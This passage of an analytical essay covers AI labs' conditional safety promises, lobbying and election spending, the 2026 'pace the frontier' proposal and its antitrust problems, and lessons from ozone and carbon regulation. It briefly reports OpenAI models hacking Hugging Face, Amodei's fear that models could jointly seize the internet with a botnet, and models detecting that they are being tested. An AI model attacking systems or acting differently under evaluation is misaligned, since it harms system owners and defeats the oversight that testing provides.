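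Anthropic already had a similar clause, which Mengesha describes as a relaxation of commitments. It made a bigger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Time reported that Anthropic would now consider delaying development only if its leaders believed both that the company was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told the magazine that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models.

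The same revision committed Anthropic to publishing regular risk reports, including the August 2026 report that disclosed the missing bioweapons filters. The public therefore got more information but a weaker promise. That information is valuable, but reporting a danger does not oblige the company to stop.

### Why a promise that depends on rivals can fail

A lab can reasonably argue for making its promise conditional, since stopping alone may only let a careless rival take its place. A conditional promise may also be more credible, because it is hard to believe that a company would keep a promise that would ruin it.

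A clause that releases a lab from its promise when a rival cheats could encourage restraint by deterring the rival from cheating. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a similar threat keeps firms to a slow pace, because each knows that if it speeds up, the other will too.

But the threat works only if the rival would rather have everyone slow down than everyone race, and expects the others to carry out the threat. Once an undeterred lab drops its safeguards, the clauses allow the rest to drop theirs too, so the least careful lab can set the standard for the whole industry.

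The more labs there are, the more likely it is that at least one will drop its safeguards and give the others a reason to relax theirs. Suppose that each of five labs has a 90% chance of keeping its safeguards for a year if the others do, and that their decisions are independent. The chance that all five keep them is 0.9^5, or about 59%, which leaves a chance of about 41% that at least one does not.

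A lab might also wrongly conclude that a rival's secret model is dangerous and relax its own safeguards, giving the rival a reason to do the same. OpenAI's requirement to confirm the danger before relaxing its safeguards makes this mistake less likely, but OpenAI itself decides whether the evidence is good enough.

Anthropic's condition about leading the race has a different weakness. Under it, if two labs each believe the other is slightly ahead, neither has to consider slowing down, even if both think catastrophe is likely. A shared outside judge could settle who is ahead, which matters for any joint promise, including those labs made in September 2026.

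### Who paid to influence climate policy

Companies can also spend money to keep voluntary promises from becoming law. In *The climate lobby*, the sociologist Robert Brulle (2018) estimated that organisations spent more than $2 billion lobbying the US Congress about climate change between 2000 and 2016, or 3.9% of all reported federal lobbying spending. Fossil fuel, power and transport companies and their trade associations together outspent environmental groups and renewable energy companies by about ten to one.

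The ratio shows which industries had the most money in the debate, but not how much of it was spent opposing climate laws. BP and the power company Duke Energy, for example, belonged to a coalition that called for a national cap on emissions. But Li and colleagues cite reports that all four oil companies they studied lobbied to block or weaken carbon pricing, including several that had publicly endorsed it.

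Brulle found that lobbying spending rose when Congress was considering climate bills that were more likely to pass. This makes it hard to measure influence, because a promising bill attracts lobbyists on both sides. Someone who only compared years might conclude that lobbying helps climate bills pass. Public records also leave out much of the effort to change opinion, such as advertising and the campaigns of the Global Climate Coalition.

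Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) tried to get around these problems in *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*. They studied a 2009 bill to cap American emissions, which passed the House of Representatives but died in the Senate. To estimate how much each listed company stood to gain or lose, they looked at how share prices moved as the bill's prospects changed. They then combined these estimates with lobbying records in a model of how spending affects a bill's chances, and concluded that lobbying had lowered the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points.

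This is better evidence than a spending total because it separates likely winners from likely losers. It is still reliable only if investors judged the bill correctly and the model describes lobbying accurately. Even if the estimate is right, the bill could easily have failed without any lobbying.

### Lobbying and election money in AI

The independent AI labs still spend much less on lobbying than large technology companies do. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million in federal lobbying, while Meta reported about $26 million. Meta's total also covers subjects such as child safety and competition law, so not all of it is AI lobbying.

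Much larger sums went into elections. In August 2025, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a group of political committees that wants one national AI policy instead of many state laws. The group said it raised $125 million that year. Its first announced target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta was preparing to spend $65 million on state elections through its own committees.

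That same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safety rules. The group hoped to raise at least $50 million. Even if it had reached that goal, Leading the Future and Meta's committees would have had almost four times as much between them.

| Group or company | Amount | What it wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025 | A national AI policy in place of state laws |
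| Meta's committees | $65 million planned by February 2026 | State politicians friendly to the AI industry |
| Anthropic's gift to Public First Action | $20 million in February 2026 | Candidates who support AI safety rules |

AI companies disagree about regulation strongly enough to fund opposing sides, but their spending doesn't show which side is winning. A donor may back a candidate who already agrees with it or who was going to win anyway, and voters choose candidates for many reasons besides AI. Election results can also understate a group's influence. A legislator who knows that a group has $125 million to spend against the next sponsor of an AI bill may decide not to write one, and no spending record would capture that decision.

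### What labs did when a bill arrived

California's SB 1047 tested the labs' support for regulation. The bill, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Its final version would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut their models down, and hire independent auditors. The state could have sued a developer whose model caused a disaster.

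Sam Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. But OpenAI opposed SB 1047, arguing that the federal government should set such rules and that the bill would drive talent out of California. Preferring federal law is defensible, but Congress had no comparable bill close to passing. In May 2025, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous", although he had proposed something close to that in 2023.

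Anthropic asked legislators to remove powers that would have let the state act before any harm occurred, and they accepted some of its proposed changes. Dario Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he did not fully endorse it. Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it. More than a hundred current and former employees of AI companies also urged the governor to sign it, including some whose employers opposed it.

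Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. The companies' opposition may have influenced him, and so may the several Democratic members of Congress who also asked for a veto.

A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed. It leaves out SB 1047's requirements that developers undergo independent audits and be able to shut down their models.

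## The attempt by AI labs to slow down together in September 2026

SB 53 sets no limit on how fast a lab may improve its models, and by 2026 the leading labs had made their promises to hold back conditional on what rivals did. A lab that wanted a slower pace therefore needed its rivals to slow down too. Between July and September 2026, staff and then executives at several labs tried to bring about a joint slowdown, mostly in public.

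### The July letter

On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies published a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of AI development. According to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026), the signers included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The next day, Fortune (2026) reported more than 1,200 signers.

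The signers wrote that society might need to buy time, that competition discouraged companies and countries from slowing down alone, and that nobody had the tools to slow everyone down together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz praised this choice because it let people sign even if they doubted that a slowdown would ever be necessary. For the same reason, the letter is only modest evidence of support for an actual slowdown.

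Most employees did not sign. According to a count that Mowshowitz quotes, which uses staff numbers from LinkedIn, about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, although senior people were more likely to sign than junior ones. akrolsmir (2026) counted 267 anonymous signatures, nearly a quarter of the total, in *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the first day's list.

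OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, though OpenAI qualified its endorsement by saying that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, said that nobody was willing to stop alone, so the labs had to coordinate. His colleague Geoff Penington warned that coordination would raise antitrust issues.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, thought the letter was too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed over whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of disaster, officials would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter understated the danger, but thought it was about as blunt as it could be without losing signatures.

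OpenAI's models had just hacked Hugging Face, and the incident made Altman more willing to talk about slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him telling a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities. On 4 September, the lawmakers behind what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI safety went further, calling on the labs to immediately set up a mutually agreed framework for pacing, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026).

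### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published his own plan, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), on 12 September, four days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which had convinced him that models could behave badly as a group. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of models could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

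Amodei used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators would confirm it. He was not proposing to stop training. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that researchers could not learn much from them about deception or loss of control. By 2026, he expected that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers spent it on alignment.

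The first step in Amodei's plan was for every frontier lab to give outside evaluators, such as METR, "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the lab kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) describes the arrangement as permanent.

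In the second step, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this could be illegal under antitrust law, so Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver. Constantin (2026) explains in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that the government would only have to permit the labs' safety talks, not join them.

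The third step was an agreement with rival states, above all China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the levels of agreement Amodei had in mind. He thought a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. Testing models before release would be harder to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. Without China, the democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead, because Chinese projects would overtake them if they slowed further.

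Inspection comes first in this plan, which fits Fudenberg and Koh's finding that firms can hold one another to a slow pace only if each soon notices when another speeds up. The plan did not include a slowdown by Anthropic alone. The company had argued that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" (news report quoted in Downes, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*) but would not create the wider deliberation that was missing.

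### What the other executives endorsed

The replies came within nine hours. According to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026), Elon Musk, whose company SpaceXAI was formerly xAI, answered first with "Dario is right." This surprised people in the industry because he had stayed out of earlier joint calls for a slowdown. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind replied last, writing that the essay "points towards the right path forward" but that the details needed working through.

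Altman replied in between. In a post reprinted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, called the evaluators "a great idea" and promised that "we will do the same". He was the only one of the three to make a specific commitment, which was about inspection. None of the executives who replied set a limit on their own lab's speed. Berkowitz pointed out that the labs had yet to show that they agreed on what "slow" meant.

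Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private.

### Who objected

David Sacks, a former Trump official, argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and said otherwise "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". An insincere lab would fail this test, but so would a sincere one in a prisoner's dilemma, which has good reason not to slow down first. The test is fairer when applied to both labs together, since both had publicly said they wanted the same thing.

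In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted Amodei's account of the commercial race but objected to letting the industry regulate itself. In a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) added that supervisors influence a bank because the government can punish it. METR has no power to punish Anthropic. Karpf also noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale. A share sale raises money for computing, so delaying it could set a lab back somewhat, but OpenAI had just accepted such a delay.

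Others suspected that the labs simply wanted to spend less. In *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, Albergotti (2026) suggested that spending billions on a race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. If so, the labs could gain from a slowdown even if their models were safe. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

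### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn the plainest cases, such as a pact to fix prices or cut output, without asking whether the companies had a good reason. They judge less obvious cases under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition.

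Suppose four labs each charge $20 a month and agree to release a better model every eight months instead of every four. After two years, a subscriber has paid the same $480 but received three new models instead of six, while each lab has saved the cost of training three models. For the customer, this resembles an agreement among oil producers to pump less.

The labs would answer that the delay makes everyone safer, but American courts have been unwilling to accept this kind of defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous.

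Much safety cooperation doesn't restrict any lab's output, so it is easier to defend. For example, labs could warn one another about attacks or agree on how to test for dangerous capabilities. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Banks and Schiff backed a bill in July 2026 that would exempt labs when they share information about threats. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing law already leaves labs more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests.

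On 18 September, six days after the essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes the plaintiffs as AI users in Florida and California. They allege that the companies agreed to slow the improvement of competing products, and they want a court order to stop the alleged agreement and damages of three times their losses.

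The subscribers based their case on public statements, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes their claim that the companies' agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies as acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The subscribers argue that the labs knew about the legal risk, because Amodei had asked for a waiver, and went ahead anyway.

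Altman is right about safety work that a lab does by itself. No antitrust law stops OpenAI from testing a model for longer, admitting inspectors or delaying a release on its own initiative. His argument is much weaker for an agreed limit on speed, the part of Amodei's plan that most depends on other labs. Lehane's statement shows that the labs were talking, but they could have been discussing test methods, and the subscribers still have to prove an agreement to slow down. To collect damages, the subscribers also have to show that they received worse products than they would have without one. Every new model the labs release makes this harder, so the labs' best defence in court is evidence that they have not slowed down.

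In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether the labs should get special protection. Its *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption and many wanted government guidance. One warned that industries had often used safety as a cover for standards that hurt competition. Another preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentive to prevent the risks themselves. The Chamber published the answers without names or a count, so they are a better guide to the range of expert opinion than to how common each view was.

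Several experts recommended a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a plan. A letter would be quicker than an act of Congress, but it would not stop private customers from suing, as the four subscribers did. The labs also could not count on a favorable answer. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for an exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. It calls the exemption broad, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow one. The administration's phrase "moat-digging" implies that the leading labs wanted to keep competitors out.

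The EU cannot offer such a waiver because it stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Constantin writes that the only safe harbour it has created since then for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. European companies that agree on a common environmental standard therefore have clearer protection than labs that agree on a common safety standard.

### What the labs had done by December

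The labs acted fairly quickly on their promises of inspection. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff had employee-like access to the company. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

About two months after Altman's post, OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), which named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

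The White House encouraged more self-policing. On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei later credited the accord with recommending industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators.

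| Part of the September plan | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Six METR staff have employee-like access |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | Four organisations have agreements |
| Limits on speed among labs in democracies | Amodei is asking for legislation |
| Antitrust waiver | The Trump administration has dismissed the labs' request as "moat-digging" |
| Agreement with China | The White House has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting incidents |

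Evidence of slower development is much harder to find. Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after the essay and Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the same month OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. These releases do not break Amodei's promise, because he had said that pacing did not mean halting technical progress. But if Anthropic can release a new flagship model every few weeks and still keep the promise, the promise does little to constrain it.

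OpenAI delayed selling shares to the public, which was the most visible thing any lab held back. The delay may spare OpenAI some pressure from investors to grow quickly, which could make caution easier later. But it does not slow any training run, and a company that stays private also avoids publishing a prospectus like Anthropic's. Finished but unreleased models are poor evidence of restraint, because labs routinely use their models internally before releasing them.

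In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a law with five elements in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement and provide for pacing the frontier more generally. He still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. He wrote that Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily.

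He also wanted any federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states could exceed. This is a better sign of sincerity than the leaked Anthropic draft, which would have overridden much state law. A company seeking lenient national rules would have no reason to invite California and New York to add stricter ones.

Amodei defended Anthropic's position near the front of the race by arguing that a leading lab can get others to improve their safety practices. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a lab can set a good example from second place, as Amodei concedes. Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate,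 so he doubts that spreading them is worth the faster progress.

### How anyone would recognise a slowdown

Amodei's plan is hard to test because, as he warned, progress would "still seem fast" under it. If AI assistance would have made the labs progress three times as fast as in 2025, and a pact held them to twice as fast, the pact would have cut their pace by a third, but an outsider would see only that it had doubled. METR's estimate that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace by October is therefore not evidence of a slowdown, but it doesn't rule one out.

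A test needs a limit that the labs write down beforehand, in units evaluators can measure. For example, a lab could cap the computing power it uses to develop its next model, or the share of research that AI does without human review. Evaluators could then record each time a lab held back a model that was ready so that it could finish a safety test. They could also check whether the share of research computing that goes to safety had risen from Anthropic's 6%. The most convincing evidence would be a lab losing customers because of a delay.

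Evaluators inside the labs are well placed to collect this evidence, but limits on publication could keep rival developers from seeing it. The redactions in METR's report on Anthropic's pace were meant to keep useful details from those developers, who also need to know whether Anthropic is going slowly. Delaying publication would be nearly as damaging, since a rival might be far ahead by the time anyone learned that it had sped up.

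METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, which suggests a way around the problem. If the two labs accepted the same limit, METR could tell each of them, and the public, whether the other had stayed within it, without publishing any research methods. This would give the labs the reassurance needed by the firms Fudenberg and Koh describe. The arrangement would still leave out Google and SpaceXAI unless they let in evaluators on the same terms, and the limit would need legal clearance.

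### Coalitions to resist limits and to ask for them

In September 2026, the heads of four rival AI labs publicly agreed within a day that their industry was moving too fast. Nothing in the history of the oil companies quite matches this. Rival oil companies also cooperated, but against regulation, which they saw as a shared problem. Through the Global Climate Coalition, they paid for a joint campaign against the Kyoto Protocol. Some energy companies did ask for limits, including BP and Duke Energy, which joined a coalition for a national cap on emissions.

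The difference fits the incentives, since a pact that binds everyone would benefit AI executives who fear for their own lives but would have done little for oil companies. Not all AI companies have acted on that interest, however. OpenAI's president helped launch Leading the Future, whose first target was the sponsor of New York's AI safety law.

American law also treats the two kinds of cooperation differently. Since 1961, the Supreme Court has generally protected competitors who jointly petition the government, even when they aim to hurt rivals. Oil companies could therefore lobby together against limits on their product with little antitrust risk, but labs that privately agree to limit theirs can face a lawsuit within a week. The same protection covers labs that jointly ask for a law to slow them all down, so the request in the July letter carries much less legal risk than a private pact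 to slow down.

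## Industries that accepted binding limits, and proposals to copy them for AI

Companies have asked for limits on their own products before. In September 1986, the chemical company DuPont called for worldwide limits on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in fridges and spray cans. DuPont had almost a quarter of the world's CFC production capacity and had opposed most limits for twelve years.

### Why DuPont changed sides

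In 1974, the chemists Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina proposed that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which would destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. A DuPont executive told a Senate panel that the idea was "purely speculative". Maxwell and Briscoe (1997) report in *There's Money in the Air* that the company also warned of the cost to an industry with 200,000 American workers, but promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat.

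DuPont's early opposition doesn't clearly count as denial, because there is little sign that its own scientists knew it was wrong. In the early 1980s, the National Academy of Sciences even cut its estimate of the likely ozone loss to 2–4%. However, Maxwell and Briscoe relied partly on help from DuPont officials, who had reason to present the company's past favourably.

The first limits hurt DuPont but not its European competitors. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, but European governments did not follow, and American producers lost an estimated 20% of the world market. This left them with too many factories, so prices stayed flat for more than a decade and the main CFCs earned little profit.

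DuPont had identified substitutes by the late 1970s, but expected them to sell for five to ten times the price of CFCs. Few customers would pay that while CFCs were still available, so the company stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. Only a legal limit could create a market for the substitutes. *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, a later article in MIT Sloan Management Review, quotes a DuPont manager as saying that chemical companies "make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

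In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The following summer, DuPont's scientists calculated that growing CFC production would significantly reduce ozone in almost every scenario they tested. Joe Steed, an environmental manager who worked on the calculations, also expected strict American rules unless the industry acted. An American law alone would have left the Europeans unrestricted, as had happened with spray cans, while a treaty would bind them too. In a statement that September, DuPont wrote that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective" and that it could supply alternatives in about five years if governments created the incentives.

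DuPont was asking only for a cap on the growth of CFCs. When governments agreed a year later to halve production, a company spokeswoman said there was no need for cuts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*. In March 1988, an international scientific panel reported that the ozone layer was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Within a week, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. The new evidence explains the timing, but the decision was easier because the company had already begun moving to substitutes.

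Smith (1998) writes that DuPont's allies in the industry felt betrayed, but they soon followed it. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, describes how producers shared the cost of safety tests on new chemicals while racing one another to sell them. DuPont made less from the change than it had hoped. Electronics companies switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions, and Congress taxed the extra profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

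AI labs share some of DuPont's reasons for wanting common rules. They face different laws in different states, and a lab may lose customers if it accepts limits that its rivals don't. But DuPont could give up CFCs and still sell hundreds of other chemicals, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on frontier models for most of their business.

The closest thing to a substitute may be a model with much longer safety testing. Such a model costs more to produce and is hard to sell while a competitor can release a riskier one sooner. A law requiring the testing would remove that disadvantage and favour the labs that are best at testing. Maxwell and Briscoe use the phrase "the green and the greedy" for a coalition of environmentalists and companies that gain from regulation.

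European officials suspected that American companies wanted CFC limits because they had secretly developed substitutes, much as the Trump administration now accuses AI labs of "moat-digging". DuPont did expect to profit from the limits, but the Montreal Protocol still protected the ozone layer. A lab's selfish motive is a reason to read its proposed rules carefully, but not to reject them. Legislators can also tax the windfall, as Congress did with CFCs.

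### Montreal, Kyoto and Paris

The United States stood to gain far more from the 1987 Montreal Protocol than it would spend. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites government estimates that the treaty would cost the country $21 billion and bring benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly by preventing skin cancer. The estimated benefits were $1,373 billion even if no other country joined. The United States was therefore like the firms in Case B, which install a safeguard whatever the others do.

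Other countries had less to gain, so the treaty gave them further reasons to join. Under UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect. Members had reason to carry out this threat, since a ban would stop production from moving to countries outside the treaty. They never had to, according to Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008). Rich countries also paid poorer members' costs of giving up CFCs. The treaty has ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018).

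Ten years after Montreal, governments negotiated the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases, with very different terms.

| | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| First cuts | 50% of CFCs by 1998 | About 5% on average for industrial countries |
| Duration | Permanent | Five years, 2008–12 |
| Developing countries | Same final limits, with more time | No limits |
| Penalty for staying out | Loss of trade in the chemicals | None |
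| How American analysts saw it | Benefits far above costs | Costs above benefits, in influential studies |

The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing a target was easy to escape. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period, but it could refuse to join that period unless it got a limit generous enough to cancel the penalty. By 2005, Canada's emissions were 25% above their 1990 level, although it had promised to bring them 6% below. The United States never ratified the treaty, and American companies that had supported limits on CFCs fought limits on carbon dioxide.

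Fossil fuels were also much harder to replace. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC production, and the gas made up a small part of the price of a fridge. Coal, oil and gas ran most of the world's power stations, factories and cars. A trade ban like Montreal's would have been hard to apply, because making two identical steel beams can produce very different emissions depending on how the factory got its electricity.

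Negotiators kept the demands of the 2015 Paris Agreement low to attract more members. Each country sets its own target and faces few legal duties. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) explain in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that negotiators weakened the agreement so that the US president could join without a Senate vote. Barrett argues in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* that the agreement gives no country assurance that the others will act.

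Frontier AI has few producers, as CFCs did, but limiting it would be expensive, as it is with fossil fuels. Much depends on whether the United States or China decides that AI safety is worth paying for even if no other country does, as the United States did with ozone. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues think a great power might act alone, for instance by enforcing safety standards that serve its own interests. But they warn that powers acting separately could also make the AI race worse.

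### How the EU carbon market works

In 2005, the EU capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry. Companies need a permit for every tonne they emit, and the number of permits equals the cap. A company that cuts its emissions can sell the permits it no longer needs.

Suppose two factories each emit 100 tonnes, and the government issues 80 permits to each. The first factory can cut emissions for €20 a tonne and the second for €80. If each cuts 20 tonnes, the total cost is €2,000. But if permits trade at €50, the first factory will cut 40 tonnes and sell 20 permits to the second. Emissions fall by the same 40 tonnes for a total cost of €800. The first factory makes a profit of €200, and the second pays €1,000 instead of €1,600.

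The EU issued too many permits at first, so prices crashed and companies had little reason to cut their emissions. Regulators later tightened the cap. The European Commission reports that emissions under the cap have halved since 2005. *The EU might weaken its landmark climate law* (Winters, 2026) cites a working paper that calls the market the "most impactful climate policy in the world".

The market caused only part of the fall. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, reports that emissions from the German industrial plants in the scheme fell by 5.5% in 2025, largely because the economy was weak. A shift to solar power has also helped, and governments supported that shift in other ways besides the market.

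Companies that accept a cap may later try to loosen it. Under current rules, the cap in the EU's carbon market falls by 4.3% a year, and will fall by 4.4% a year from 2028. In July 2026, the European Commission proposed slowing this to 3.7% a year from 2031 and 1.7% from 2036, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes ETS reform to ease industry's decarbonization burden* (2026). The proposal would also let companies keep some free permits for longer. CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) attributes the proposal to industry pressure. In November, Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reported further weakening. The proposal is not yet law.

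### Permits for computing power

In February 2026, the World Economic Forum published *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, in which Christoph proposes capping the total computing power that labs may use for high-stakes training runs. Labs would buy and sell permits for this computing power, as companies do for carbon emissions. Independent evaluators would judge each lab's safeguards, and a lab with weak safeguards would need more permits for the same run. Random audits and rising fines would deter cheating, and money from permit auctions could pay for inspectors in poorer countries.

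Suppose two labs each plan a run of 100 units. Evaluators give the careful lab a multiplier of 0.8 and the careless one a multiplier of 1.5, so the careful lab needs 80 permits and the careless one needs 150. At $1 million a permit, weak safeguards cost the careless lab an extra $70 million.

The EU carbon market works partly because regulators can measure emissions. Computing power can also be measured fairly well, since cloud companies already record and bill for the use of their chips. But the market also relies on every tonne of carbon dioxide doing the same damage, whoever emits it. As Christoph concedes, "Compute is not harm". The same amount of computing power can produce a harmless model or a dangerous one.

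Trading permits for computing power would be riskier than trading carbon permits. Ten modest training runs may use as much computing power as one enormous run, but the enormous run is more likely to produce a model with dangerous new abilities. If a regulator capped only the total, the richest lab could buy everyone else's permits for that one run, so the regulator would also need to limit the size of each run. A fixed cap would also become looser every year, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

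The multiplier is meant to solve the problem by adjusting for danger. However, Christoph prefers regulating computing power to regulating capabilities because judgements about capabilities are subjective, and the multiplier depends on such a judgement. If evaluators could measure danger reliably, a regulator could charge for it directly.

Setting a cap too high at first could also be harder to correct for AI than for emissions. The EU could tighten its emissions cap later because a few extra years of emissions add only a little to the total in the atmosphere. But a lab might train a dangerous model before anyone tightened a cap on computing power.

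### Limits that depend on what a model can do

A law could instead impose limits once a model reaches a particular capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a report from the think tank Chatham House, calls for governments to agree in advance on "red lines" for unacceptable risks. This would target the danger more directly than a cap on computing power.

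The Montreal Protocol shows how binding limits on AI might develop. Governments started with a list of chemicals and a 50% cut, then agreed in 1990 to phase out CFCs completely as the evidence grew. They could enforce the limits because a laboratory can identify a CFC from a sample. AI capabilities are harder to establish, because a model's score can change with its instructions and some models detect that they are being tested. An independent regulator would at least prevent a lab from revising its own threshold and judging whether the lab had crossed it, as Anthropic did.

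Cooperation collapsed in the poker-chip experiment when participants were uncertain where catastrophe began. That uncertainty is less of a problem for a legal threshold with a penalty, because each lab knows the penalty for crossing it, even though the threshold may be too high or too low. A speed limit similarly slows drivers down even though nobody knows the exact speed at which they would crash.

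### A club with penalties for outsiders

Nordhaus's climate club would reward countries for joining and penalise those that stayed out, for example with tariffs. An AI club could give access to advanced chips and cloud computing only to members that accepted common safety rules and inspections.

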